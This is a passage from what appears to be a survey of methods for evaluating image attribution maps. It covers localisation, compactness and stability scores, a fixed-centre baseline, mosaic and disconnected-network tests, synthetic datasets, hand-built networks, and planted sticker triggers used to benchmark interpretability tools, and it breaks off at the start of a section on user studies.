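Researchers also disagree about whether RectGrad avoids the image-recovery problem. Kim and colleagues say it does, because its thresholds break the assumptions of the original proof. They also found that its maps often changed when they altered an image to change the prediction. But Sixt and colleagues found that RectGrad maps hardly depend on the later layers, and Zheng and colleagues extended the recovery theory to cover RectGrad. At least some of the maps' clarity probably comes from redrawing the image.

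A noisy map can thus accurately record either scattered evidence or sensitivities that had little to do with the prediction, and the two can look the same. Whether a map looks noisy or clean is therefore only weak evidence of how well it describes the decision.

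## Overlap with objects, compactness and stability

People like a map that falls on the object, concentrates on a small area and stays the same when the picture changes slightly, and researchers have scores for each of these qualities. The scores take little compute, and most don't need damaged images or retrained models, but a map made without using the model can do well on all of them.

### Overlap with the marked object

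Localisation scores compare a map with a box or exact outline that people drew around the object. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) introduced one such score, the pointing game, in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*. It uses only the map's highest point, which is a hit if it lands on an object of the named class. The score is the percentage of hits, averaged over classes. They accepted points up to 15 pixels outside the marked region so that very coarse maps could compete. For an object of 30 by 30 pixels, that margin roughly quadruples the target area.

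Intersection over union (IoU) needs a cut-off. If $A$ is the set of pixels above the cut-off and $B$ the marked object,

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

IoU is the usual measure in weakly supervised localisation, where researchers train a classifier on image labels alone and then use its maps to find objects. They draw the tightest box around the selected pixels and typically count the box as correct if its IoU with the human-drawn box is at least 0.5.

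Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, proposed relevance mass accuracy, which needs no cut-off. For a map without negative values, it is the share of the map's total that falls on the object:

$$\text{Mass accuracy} = \frac{\sum_{i \in B} M_i}{\sum_{i} M_i}$$

Unlike IoU, it doesn't penalise a map for highlighting only part of the object, which may be all the model used.

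Suppose a photograph has 16 cells, with a boat in the four central cells (in bold) and water along the bottom. Here are two maps:

$$\text{Boat map}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0&0\\0&\mathbf{6}&\mathbf{3}&0\\0&\mathbf{3}&\mathbf{2}&1\\1&1&1&1\end{pmatrix}\qquad \text{Water map}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0&0\\0&\mathbf{1}&\mathbf{1}&0\\1&\mathbf{1}&\mathbf{1}&1\\3&6&3&2\end{pmatrix}$$

The values in each map add up to 20. The boat map has 14 of the 20 on the boat, so its mass accuracy is 0.70. A cut-off at half the maximum selects three cells, all on the boat, so its IoU is 3/4 = 0.75. The water map has a mass accuracy of 0.20, less than the 0.25 of a uniform map. Its IoU is 0, and its highest point is outside the boat.

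IoU depends heavily on the cut-off. The boat map's IoU is 1.00 with a cut-off at a fifth of the maximum and 0.40 at a tenth. Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) found in *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* that the best cut-off varied widely between datasets and networks. Published results on bird photographs had risen from 49.4 to 62.3 percent since class activation mapping (CAM), the forerunner of Grad-CAM. But when Choe and colleagues gave every method its best cut-off and the same labelled images for tuning, none of the later methods beat CAM on average.

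Localisation scores can also rank the same methods differently. Zhang and colleagues tested two versions of their method, Excitation Backprop, which passes a signal back through positive weights only. The contrastive version subtracts a map for "not an elephant" from the map for "elephant". On the network GoogLeNet, it scored higher than the plain version in the pointing game on PASCAL VOC 2007, with 85.1 percent against 79.3. But its boxes on ImageNet were wrong 57.0 percent of the time, against 38.7 for the plain version. The subtraction leaves mainly the most distinctive part of the object, which is enough for pointing but not for drawing a box around the whole object.

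### When the model relies on the background

If a classifier recognises boats by the water, the correct map highlights the water, but every overlap score gives that map a low value. *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2020) states the underlying assumption that a well-trained model bases its prediction on the object itself. Arras and colleagues point to evidence against this, such as classifiers that fail to recognise a cow on a beach or that detect a herd of sheep in an empty green landscape.

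Zhang and colleagues consider it a failure that their method marked the tap when the target was a sink, which they attribute to the two usually appearing together. But if the network had learned to recognise sinks by their taps, the map was accurate and the pointing game should not have counted it as a miss.

Choe and colleagues proved that even perfect knowledge of the evidence can fail to locate the object. They imagine scoring each patch of a photograph by the exact probability that a photograph containing such a patch shows a duck. Suppose half of all patches come from duck photographs. Water makes up 40 percent of the patches in those photographs and 5 percent elsewhere, while ducks' feet, or feet like them, make up 3 percent and 0.5 percent. Then

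$$p(\text{duck}\mid\text{water}) = \frac{40}{40+5} = 0.89, \qquad p(\text{duck}\mid\text{feet}) = \frac{3}{3+0.5} = 0.86$$

Any cut-off low enough to include the feet also includes the water, so no cut-off can produce an outline of the duck, even though the scores correctly describe the evidence for "duck".

### Compactness

Compactness scores measure how far a map concentrates its total in a few pixels. One is entropy, which Bhatt and colleagues used as a measure of complexity. It treats each pixel's share of the total as a probability:

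$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{|M_i|}{\sum_j |M_j|}$$

Lower is better. A single bright pixel has an entropy of 0, and a uniform map of $d$ pixels has the maximum, $\ln d$. Another score is Gini sparseness, which borrows a measure of income inequality. With the absolute values sorted from smallest, $m_1$, to largest, $m_d$,

$$G = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{d} \frac{m_k}{\sum_j m_j}\cdot\frac{d-k+\frac12}{d}$$

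A uniform map scores 0, and a single bright pixel scores $1 - 1/d$, close to 1 for any real image.

The boat map and the water map both have an entropy of 2.06 and a Gini sparseness of 0.60, because they contain the same 16 numbers in different places. Compactness scores ignore location, so four bright cells forming a square score the same as four in the corners, although most people would find the square easier to take in. The *User guidelines* for Quantus, an open-source library of evaluation scores, mention entropy as an example of a score that may not measure the quality it claims to. Compactness is also a poor guide to faithfulness, because a compact map is wrong if the model relies on texture all over the photograph.

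### Stability

Stability scores measure how much a map moves when the image changes slightly. Yeh and colleagues defined maximum sensitivity as the largest change in the map over all images $x'$ within a distance $r$ of the original. The local Lipschitz estimate of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola divides each change in the map by the change in the image that caused it:

$$\mathrm{Sens}_{\max} = \max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert \le r} \lVert M(x') - M(x)\rVert, \qquad L = \max_{0<\lVert x'-x\rVert \le r} \frac{\lVert M(x') - M(x)\rVert}{\lVert x'-x\rVert}$$

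Lower is better for both maximum sensitivity and the Lipschitz estimate. For example, suppose a disturbance of size 0.1 changes a map by 1.4, and another of size 0.2 changes it by 2. Maximum sensitivity is the largest change, 2, while the Lipschitz estimate is the largest ratio of change to disturbance size, 1.4/0.1 = 14. Researchers can only try a sample of nearby images, so the true maximum may be higher. Multiplying every value in a map by ten also multiplies both scores by ten, so maps need a common scale before comparison.

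These scores are based on the assumption that similar images should have similar maps. Quantus warns that "similar" here means similar to the human eye, which may not match how the model represents the images. If a tiny change in the image makes the model rely on a different kind of evidence, a faithful map has to change too.

### A fixed dot in the centre

All of these scores can favour a map that ignores both the image and the model. *On Label Granularity and Object Localization* (2022) gives the formula for one, a bright spot in the middle of the image. A pixel at distance $t$ from the centre has the value

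$$C(t) = e^{-t^2/2\sigma^2}$$

The width $\sigma$ sets how quickly the spot fades. That paper used a broad spot, with $\sigma = 56$ for an image 224 pixels wide. Reducing $\sigma$ to 5 gives a dot with an entropy of about 6.1, the same as a map spread evenly over 427 pixels, which is less than 1 percent of the image. A map spread evenly over the whole image has an entropy of 10.8. Because the dot never moves, its maximum sensitivity and Lipschitz estimate are exactly 0, the best possible values.

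In the 16-cell photograph, the equivalent of the dot is a map with equal values in the four central cells and zeros elsewhere:

| Score | Better value | Boat map | Water map | Fixed dot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass accuracy | higher | 0.70 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| IoU at half the maximum | higher | 0.75 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Entropy | lower | 2.06 | 2.06 | 1.39 |
| Gini sparseness | higher | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

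The dot has the best score in every row. If the boat were one cell further to the right, the dot's mass accuracy would fall to 0.50 and its IoU to 0.33, but its compactness and stability would not change.

Photographers tend to centre their subjects, so the dot also does well on real datasets. In the original pointing game, always choosing the centre scored 69.5 percent on PASCAL VOC 2007, while layer-wise relevance propagation scored 68.1 percent on one of the networks. On COCO, which has more crowded scenes, choosing the centre scored only 27.7 percent. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019) repeated the test on newer software in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*. The "difficult" columns cover images in which the named class fills less than a quarter of the picture and at least one other class is present.

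| Map | VGG-16, all | VGG-16, difficult | ResNet-50, all | ResNet-50, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre point | 69.6 | 42.4 | 69.6 | 42.4 |
| Deconvolution | 67.5 | 44.2 | 68.6 | 44.7 |
| Gradient | 76.3 | 56.9 | 72.3 | 56.8 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 75.9 | 53.0 | 77.2 | 59.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 86.6 | 74.0 | 90.4 | 82.3 |

Deconvolution did worse than the centre point on the full set and only slightly better on the difficult images. Choe and colleagues found something similar on OpenImages, a dataset with outlined objects. A centred blob scored 46.7 on pixel average precision, which combines precision and recall over all cut-offs. SmoothGrad scored 49.1 and 48.3 on two networks but 39.6 on ResNet-50. The SmoothGrad maps were heavily blurred first, a step that had improved localisation for both SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients in preliminary tests. Overlap scores therefore seem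 to share some of the bias toward smooth maps that affects retraining tests.

### COSE

A fixed dot fails as soon as a test also requires the map to change when it should. Daroya, Sun and Maji built this requirement into *COSE*, a score with two parts:

1. Consistency is the average structural similarity (SSIM) between the maps before and after a change that leaves the prediction the same. The changes include blurring, altering the contrast or colours, flipping, rotating and shifting the image. For flips, rotations and shifts, the test reverses the movement before comparing the maps.
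2. Sensitivity is the average of 1 − SSIM when the prediction does change, either because the image changed or because the map comes from an earlier stage of the model's training.
3. COSE is the harmonic mean of the two, as a percentage:

$$\mathrm{COSE} = 100 \times \frac{2 \cdot \text{consistency} \cdot \text{sensitivity}}{\text{consistency} + \text{sensitivity}}$$

A nearly constant map with a consistency of 0.95 and a sensitivity of 0.02 scores 3.9 percent, whereas an ordinary average would give it 48.5 percent. Generating new random numbers for every map would also fail, because the constant changes would make consistency low. Using earlier stages of training avoids the need for models with scrambled weights, which Daroya and colleagues considered unlike anything a user would encounter.

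They tested seven attribution methods on five datasets and eight models, half of them convolutional networks and half transformers. The average scores were:

| Method | COSE |
|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 64.66 |
| Blur Integrated Gradients | 63.23 |
| Integrated Gradients | 61.33 |
| LIME | 60.11 |
| SmoothGrad | 57.94 |
| Guided Integrated Gradients | 54.73 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 54.59 |

One variant of Integrated Gradients reaches the image through increasingly sharp versions of it, and the other by changing the pixels with the smallest gradients first. Grad-CAM ranked first in 65 percent of the 40 combinations of model and dataset, but did badly on bird species with ResNet-50, scoring 44.01 against 60.05 for Integrated Gradients. Daroya and colleagues suggest that its broad highlights hide the small differences between species.

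Every method scored higher on average for transformers than for convolutional networks, and Daroya and colleagues concluded that transformers have better explanations. The score can't establish that, because it doesn't measure whether the highlighted pixels affected the prediction. If a method displayed a different fixed pattern for each predicted class, its map would stay the same under changes of colour and change whenever the prediction did. It would score well on both parts of COSE without identifying any evidence in the image.

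### Localisation against faithfulness in recent results

Studies from 2026 show that overlap and faithfulness can diverge widely. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) tested maps for a detector of AI-generated images on 200 frames. An edge detector scored highest in the pointing game at 0.650, ahead of occlusion at 0.605 and the centre point at 0.560. The faithfulness results did not match any of the localisation rankings. One method beat the baseline on both faithfulness measures, yet its pixel average precision was 0.138, below that of a random map.

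*READ* (2026) introduces an attribution method for video models and compares it with another method, MambaLRP, on two overlap scores, with opposite results. MambaLRP's highest point fell inside the marked boxes more often, but a larger share of READ's positive values fell there. Because the marked objects tend to be near the centre of the frame, the paper also reports controls that ignore the video's content and measures faithfulness separately.

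Coarse maps also tend to lose overlap on small objects. A brain tumour covering 2 percent of a scan fills about one cell of a 7 by 7 grid. Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) combined coarse and fine layers in *SVD-Fusion CAM*, and their pointing-game result improved by 21 percentage points for the smallest objects but only 1 point for the largest. Some of the gain on small objects therefore comes from the finer grid and doesn't require a more accurate account of the model's decision. They also report deletion, insertion and weight randomisation alongside overlap, and describe a map that was faithful but poorly localised because the model used context.

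Researchers can also train a classifier with a penalty on maps that highlight areas outside the marked object, a method called explanation regularisation. This might change what the network relies on, or only change the maps. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) warns in its title against assuming that maps that match the object better also reflect the network's reasoning better.

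### When these scores are informative

Overlap is good evidence when we have independent reason to think the model relies on the object. Arras and colleagues used artificial scenes whose plain grey background contains no information about the answer. For ordinary photographs, Choe and colleagues suggest adding pictures of the background without the object. In the duck example, adding enough pictures of empty ponds to make water as common in photographs without ducks as in those with them would lower $p(\text{duck}\mid\text{water})$ from 0.89 to 0.50. Feet would then be much stronger evidence than water, and a classifier would gain little from using the pond.

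Crowded pictures also make overlap more informative, because a map has to pick out the named class from the others. Grad-CAM beat the centre point by 17 points for VGG-16 and 21 for ResNet-50 on the full VOC set, and by 32 and 40 points on the difficult images. Its lead grew where the centre was a worse guess, so a preference for centred blobs can't explain it.

Compactness and stability matter mostly because someone has to read the map. A map that gives nearly equal values to 50,000 pixels may be perfectly accurate, but it won't help anyone decide where to look. If a map changes completely with a little camera noise, a reader can't know which version to act on. It makes sense to use these scores to choose between maps that have already passed a faithfulness test. However, only user studies can show whether people work better with the more compact or better-localised map.

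Quantus recommends including a random map as a control for any score. That control is too easy to beat on compactness and stability, because random values are scattered and change each time they are drawn. A fixed central dot is a much harder baseline. If a method can't beat it on overlap, its overlap score is no evidence that its maps locate anything.

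## Tests in which the cause of the prediction is known

Researchers rarely know whether a network relies on the marked object in an ordinary photograph, so some design tests to control what it relies on. They combine photographs into a grid, rewire the network, generate artificial scenes, set the network's weights by hand or train it to respond to a small sticker. They can then compare the map with a known answer, although some of these designs make that answer more certain than others do.

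### Mosaics of photographs

Arias-Duart, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues (2021), in *Focus! Rating XAI Methods and Finding Biases*, joined four photographs into a two-by-two mosaic. Two came from a target class and two from other classes, in random positions. Their Focus score is the share of a map's positive values that falls on the two target photographs when the method explains the target class:

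$$\text{Focus} = \frac{R(\text{target}_1) + R(\text{target}_2)}{R(\text{whole mosaic})}$$

$R$ is the sum of the positive values in an area. Higher scores are better, and a random map scores about 0.5. The test leaves every photograph intact and doesn't require the evidence to lie on the object. If a classifier recognises boats by the water, a map of the water scores well as long as the other two photographs contain no water.

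Arias-Duart and colleagues tested three convolutional networks on four datasets. These are the lowest and highest mean scores over the 12 combinations (six for LIME, which was too slow for the rest):

| Method | Lowest mean Focus | Highest mean Focus |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| LIME | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.50 | 0.69 |
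| SmoothGrad | 0.50 | 0.58 |

The score depends on what the network has learned. Grad-CAM averaged 0.94 on a network trained to tell cats from dogs and 0.49 on one with random weights.

Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad score close to chance here, but Focus ignores negative values, which matters for noisy maps. For example, a map's positive values might add up to 60 on the target photographs and 50 on the others, and its negative values to −40 and −60. Its Focus would be 60/110 = 0.55, close to chance. But its totals would be +20 on the target photographs and −10 on the others, so the map does give the right class more net attribution.

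Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, provide evidence that this happens in practice. They used a similar score on mosaics of photographs from four different classes, and blurred Integrated Gradients maps so that neighbouring positive and negative values cancelled out. With a filter 257 pixels wide, the maps for a VGG11 network scored higher than Grad-CAM's. Blurring a random map would not make it single out any photograph, so the original maps must already have contained information that the score did not reflect. Blurring also helped gradient times input on VGG11, but not on ResNet-18 or on a VGG11 with batch normalisation, a layer that recentres the signals. Rao and colleagues think this layer scrambles the signs of the contributions.

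They also found that Grad-CAM's lead is partly due to its easier task. Grad-CAM usually explains only the step from the last convolutional layer to the class score, while Integrated Gradients explains the whole network. When both explained only that step, the two methods located the right photograph about equally well.

Fresz, Loercher and Huber pointed out in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (FAccT 2024) that the Focus score corresponds to precision in ordinary classification, and they added scores that also use negative attribution values. One is specificity, the share of attribution on the other photographs that is negative. In the example above, it is 60/(60 + 50) = 0.55.

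The extra scores showed faults that Focus does not detect. B-cos networks, which produce their own explanations, had high precision but a specificity near 0, because their explanations contain hardly any negative values. On ImageNet mosaics, every method's mean specificity for a ResNet-50 was below 0.6.

Fresz and colleagues also checked how consistently the Focus score ranks methods from one mosaic to the next. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for random rankings. For a ResNet-50, alpha was 0.88 on mosaics of tabby cats and sports cars, and 0.71 on ImageNet. For VGG11, it stayed below 0.6. So a ranking from a few mosaics may not hold for others, especially with VGG11.

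Consistency doesn't make the score valid. Precision fell sharply on mosaics of Bernese and Greater Swiss mountain dogs, but the two breeds share most of their features, so a faithful map for one may well highlight the other. Fresz and colleagues acknowledge that a map with a single bright pixel on a target photograph gets a perfect score. The mosaics are also less natural than the photographs in them. In an appendix, they report that the ResNet-50's top prediction was one class on 27 percent of the cat and car mosaics and the other on 17.5 percent, although each class was in its top five about three-quarters of the time.

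### Networks with disconnected regions

In a mosaic test, the network may have found evidence for "peacock" in a photograph of something else. Rao and colleagues removed this possibility by changing the network. In their DiFull test, each photograph in the grid passes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own final classifier. The score for the top-left photograph can't depend on the other three, so any attribution to them must be wrong.

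The test includes a second photograph of the same class in the bottom-right corner, to catch methods that highlight anything resembling the class. Grad-CAM failed because it averages the gradient over the whole grid before weighting the learned patterns. Suppose a pattern has value 1 in both the top-left and bottom-right corners. The gradient is 1 in the top-left corner and 0 in the three disconnected corners, so its average is 0.25. Grad-CAM multiplies the pattern by this average everywhere, which gives both corners 0.25, so half of the attribution goes to a photograph that had no influence on the prediction. Layer-CAM, a variant that keeps the gradient of each position separate, gives the top-left corner 1 and the bottom-right corner 0.

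Gradient-based methods did almost perfectly, since the gradient for a disconnected pixel is zero. Occlusion also did well, because covering a disconnected photograph doesn't change the prediction. RISE placed its values well on only about half of the images, because its random masks often cover parts of several photographs at once, which spreads the attribution among them.

Guided Backpropagation was among the methods that scored almost perfectly, even though it mostly redraws the image. DiFull only tests whether a map stays inside the region that could have mattered. A method that redraws the top-left photograph and leaves the rest blank passes, whatever the network used within that photograph. Rao and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Failing the test is much more informative than passing it. Grad-CAM's failure follows from its formula, so it doesn't depend on an unusual network.

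### Artificial scenes

Researchers can generate pictures themselves to learn which part of a picture mattered. Arras and colleagues built CLEVR-XAI from computer-drawn scenes of 3 to 10 simple objects on a plain grey surface. A network answers questions about each scene, such as the colour of the small metal cube, and the correct region is the object the question asks about. The dataset has 10,000 scenes, 39,761 simple questions with one relevant object each, and 100,000 complex questions that involve comparing, counting or locating several objects.

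The questions make it harder for an uninformative map to pass this test. Two questions about the same scene can have different correct regions, so neither an edge detector nor a fixed central dot can do well on both. The objects also vary in number, size and position, and often partly hide one another.

Arras and colleagues still have to assume that a network which answers correctly has used the intended object. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) show in *AttributionLab* that this assumption can be false. They trained a network on images in which objects in the centre and at the edge both determined the label. The network reached 100 percent accuracy but used only the objects at the edge. A map that correctly left out the centre would have scored badly in a test that expected both groups of objects to be marked.

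*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) avoids this assumption by measuring what the trained network uses. It contains 50,000 training images and 500 test images of 50 imaginary bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. Researchers can redraw any test image without one of these parts and record how far the class score falls.

The redrawn birds are not out-of-distribution inputs, because half of the training images also had parts removed at random. If the remaining parts fitted several species, the network learned to accept all of them. The main test of correctness compares the ranking of the five parts by the map with their ranking by the fall in the score:

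$$\text{Correctness} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\bar\rho}{2}$$

Correctness is $(1+\bar\rho)/2$, where $\bar\rho$ is the rank correlation between the map's ranking of the parts and the ranking found by removing them, averaged over all test images. A random map therefore scores 0.5 on average. Suppose removing the parts shows that the order of importance is beak, wings, tail, feet, eyes, but the map ranks them beak, tail, wings, eyes, feet. The rank correlation for that image is 0.8, which gives a correctness of 0.9.

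A separate test of class sensitivity explains the same bird for two other species, each of which shares two different parts with it. The map for each species should favour that species' parts, and guessing scores 0.5. These are some of the results for VGG16, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT):

| Method | Correctness, VGG16 | Correctness, ResNet-50 | Correctness, ViT | Class sensitivity, VGG16 | Class sensitivity, ResNet-50 | Class sensitivity, ViT |
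|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.48 |
| RISE | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Gradient times input | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.67 |

The highest correctness among all 24 combinations of method and network was 0.79, which corresponds to an average rank correlation of only 0.58. Many of the same maps were much better at finding the important parts than at ranking them. For VGG16, keeping only the parts that Integrated Gradients marked as important preserved the prediction 92 percent of the time. Hesse and colleagues suggest that the methods may be inaccurate, or that one number per region is too simple a description of the network.

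Integrated Gradients was almost random on the Focus score, but here it had the best overall average among the methods that work on any of the three networks. One likely reason is that Hesse and colleagues add up positive and negative values within each part, which cancels much of the noise. When they dropped the signs, the method's class sensitivity on ResNet-50 fell from 0.98 to 0.86.

Redundancy is a problem here too. If either the beak or the tail is enough to identify a species, both appear unimportant. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that the measurement treats each part separately, though a real network might not.

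### Networks with weights set by hand

Zhang and colleagues chose every weight in a network that outputs the most common colour among several coloured patches on a plain background. They therefore know that it counts every pixel in the patches equally and does not use the background.

The network is built from ReLU units like an ordinary one. Two layers of them can test whether a brightness $x$, a whole number, exceeds $i$:

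$$G_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x - i) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x - i - 1)\big)$$

This is 1 if $x$ is greater than $i$ and 0 otherwise. Subtracting $G_N$ from $G_{N-1}$ gives a detector $I_N$ that responds only to the number $N$. Three such detectors recognise a colour with red, green and blue values $R$, $G$ and $B$:

$$C(r,g,b) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) - 2\big)$$

If all three values match, the sum is 3 and the output is 1. If only two match, the output is 0. Later layers count the matching pixels. Pixels of the target colour raise the output probability, and pixels of the other patch colours lower it. One version of the network has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters.

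Zhang and colleagues combined precision and recall into a score from 0 to 1, and counted 0.5 or more as a pass. The settings of a method often decided the outcome:

- Integrated Gradients and occlusion passed when the reference colour was the true background, a very dark grey with the value 20 in each channel. Both failed with black.
- LIME passed when a recent segmentation model, SAM, divided the image into regions, but failed with an older technique called Felzenszwalb segmentation.
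- DeepSHAP, which approximates Shapley values using the network's internal signals, passed when the test ignored signs. It failed when the test looked separately at evidence for and against the class.
- Grad-CAM passed on the positive evidence, after Zhang and colleagues blurred the correct answer to allow for its coarse maps.

The difference between black and very dark grey is hard to see, but it changed the results for two methods. For a photograph, nobody knows the true background value, or whether one exists. These failures are therefore better evidence about particular settings than about Integrated Gradients or occlusion in general.

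The same design can test the scores. Zhang and colleagues ranked the attribution methods by comparing them with the correct answer, then checked whether deletion, insertion and Sensitivity-N (a correlation score like faithfulness correlation) gave a similar ranking. They also built a second version of the network that responds unpredictably to unfamiliar colours, to imitate how an ordinary network may respond to out-of-distribution inputs. The table shows each score's rank correlation with the ranking based on the correct answer.

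| Score | Ignores unfamiliar colours | Responds unpredictably |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.81 | 0.65 |

The unpredictable response is the only change here, so it must have caused the lower correlations. In the second network, insertion scores were almost useless for identifying which methods were faithful. It is less clear how much this matters for trained networks, because Zhang and colleagues chose the strength of the effect themselves.

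### Planted triggers

Researchers can also plant a cause in a network that classifies ordinary photographs. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Interpretability Tools for Deep Neural Networks*, fine-tuned a ResNet-50 so that certain triggers changed its prediction. They trained it to label a picture with a smiley-face sticker a "bullfrog" and a wallet with a green star an "orangutan". They added a sticker to one in every 3,000 training images and changed the label to match. Afterwards, each sticker caused the intended error on at least 85 percent of the images it was meant to work on, while overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points.

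The correct map is 1 on the sticker and 0 elsewhere. Casper and colleagues compared it with maps from 16 attribution methods on 100 images, using the average absolute difference per pixel. Most methods did better than an edge detector most of the time. But only occlusion consistently did better than a blank map, which is 0 everywhere, and most of the other methods did worse than the blank map almost every time.

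A map can easily score worse than a blank map on this measure, so such a result is less damning than it sounds. The following table assumes a trigger that covers 4 percent of a 224 by 224 image. The last column gives the Pearson correlation between the map and the mask.

| Map | Average error (lower is better) | Correlation (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 everywhere | 0.040 | undefined |
| 1 on the trigger, 0.05 elsewhere | 0.048 | 1.00 |
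| 1 on a single trigger pixel, 0 elsewhere | just under 0.040 | 0.02 |
| 1 on half of the trigger, −1 on the other half, 0 elsewhere | 0.040 | 0 |

Anyone looking at the second map would find the trigger immediately, but it scores worse than the blank map because a faint haze over 96 percent of the image adds up to more than the whole trigger. The third map scores best, although it would be easy to overlook. The real stickers were larger, at 64 by 64 pixels, or 8.2 percent of the image. At that size, a map that marks the sticker perfectly still scores worse than a blank map if its values over the rest of the image average more than about 0.09.

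The comparison with the blank map therefore shows mainly that most methods put a noticeable amount of attribution outside the sticker, not that they failed to point to it. Casper and colleagues similarly noted that a map can be informative without matching the trigger exactly.

A later version of the paper replaced the average error with the correlation and added a second network, VGG19. Only occlusion now consistently beat the edge detector. Five other methods beat it modestly on average: plain gradients, LIME, Shapley value sampling, and two methods that remove or shuffle features. The earlier success against the edge detector was probably due in part to the average error, which penalises every bright line that an edge detector draws across a photograph.

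Occlusion's lead is the most solid result, because it held under both measures and every method was tested on the same images and mask. But the test may favour occlusion, because its maps consist of solid patches, much like the mask. A method that marked only the smile on the sticker would score lower even if the network relied only on the smile. Correlation also disadvantages methods whose maps mix positive and negative values, as the last row of the table shows. Casper and colleagues caution that occlusion is known to have trouble with very small features, very large ones and groups of features.

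### Causes that nobody suspects

The trigger test uses a mask that an engineer would not have. An engineer who suspects the smiley face can check whether the map highlights it. Otherwise, they have to notice it among all the other bright areas, and they need an image that contains it. A network's owner may have no such image, in which case no attribution map can reveal the trigger.

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested whether attribution maps help people find bugs, including spurious correlations, where a feature only happens to predict the label in the training data. The methods generally struggled, and Casper and colleagues describe their own results as consistent with this. They also object that the test used images containing the spurious feature, so looking through the training data could have served the same purpose. Denain and Steinhardt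 similarly found in *Auditing Visualizations* (2022) that methods for making models transparent struggle to detect anomalous behaviour.

Heatmaps can still reveal unexpected causes, as when they helped Lapuschkin and colleagues find the copyright watermark on the horse photographs. But that watermark was common and always looked much the same, which makes it easier to notice than most shortcuts. Other causes have no location. Some of the triggers planted by Casper and colleagues gave the whole picture a texture such as jaguar fur or wood grain, and a heatmap can't show that this texture was responsible.

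Mosaics can also be used to look for misleading cues without guessing in advance what they are. Arias-Duart and colleagues looked for pairs of classes with unusually low Focus scores and showed people the best- and worst-scoring mosaics for each pair. Focus for "peacock" was 0.82 in one mosaic of peacocks and common iguanas but 0.49 in another, where Grad-CAM highlighted the round scale on the iguana's cheek, which resembles the eye-spots on a peacock's feathers. For "classroom" against "kindergarten", the score was lower when a classroom photograph showed no tables.

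These are selected examples, and the explanation comes from people looking at the maps. Covering the iguana's scale and measuring the "peacock" score would test that explanation directly. Still, the low scores narrow a thousand classes to a few pairs worth examining, which is a more realistic use of a map than confirming a cause the researcher already knows.

Unknown triggers are hard to find with other tools too. Casper and colleagues tested nine tools that generate pictures of what a network responds to and need no images containing the trigger. They asked 1,000 people to pick the trigger from eight options. With the best single tool, people chose correctly less than half of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for guessing. None of the tools worked for the texture triggers.

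### Whether planted causes are too simple

The main objection to these tests is that planted causes are simpler than natural ones. A planted sticker has a clear outline and a strong effect, while an ordinary classifier may base its prediction on hundreds of weak clues. Casper and colleagues accept that finding a planted trigger may be much easier than real debugging. Success on such a test is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on a natural shortcut.

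Zhang and colleagues reply that their test is only meant to catch failures. One counterexample is enough to refute the claim that a method works on any network of a certain kind, and if the method fails under controlled conditions, there is little reason to trust it elsewhere. Hesse and colleagues similarly argue that artificial birds remain useful as long as methods perform poorly on them. They also tried real backgrounds and textured parts, which the networks learned to ignore, and the results hardly changed.

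The reply is convincing only if the artificial case is easier in every way that matters, and it may not be. The hand-written network responds to a colour only when all three values match exactly, and a trained network is unlikely to change its output so abruptly. A gradient-based method could struggle with that abrupt change and still do reasonably well on photographs. One counterexample also doesn't show how often a method fails in practice.

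Failures with a known cause are the most likely to recur outside the test. Grad-CAM highlights the disconnected duplicate because it averages gradients across positions, and it does the same on any photograph where only one of two similar objects affected the prediction. A low score with no known cause, like that of most methods in the trigger test, is harder to generalise from, because sticker size, the treatment of signs and the choice of measure could each have contributed. Hesse and colleagues recommend running tests on natural images alongside the artificial ones. Their results also support varying the network, since Grad-CAM's class sensitivity ranged from 0.93 on VGG16 to 0.48 on the vision transformer with the same birds.

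## Whether maps and their scores help people

A map can correctly identify a planted cause and still not help the person reading it. Researchers measure usefulness by giving people a task with a right answer, such as deciding whether a classifier has made a mistake, and comparing how well they do with different maps. In most of these experiments the maps helped a little or not at all, and deletion and localisation scores were poor predictors of which maps would help.

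### Spotting a classifier's mistakes

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 lay people whether a ResNet-34 had labelled photographs correctly. Everyone saw the photograph, the predicted label and the network's confidence. Most people also saw one of four aids:

- a Grad-CAM map
- a map from Extremal Perturbations, which searches for the pixels that best preserve the prediction
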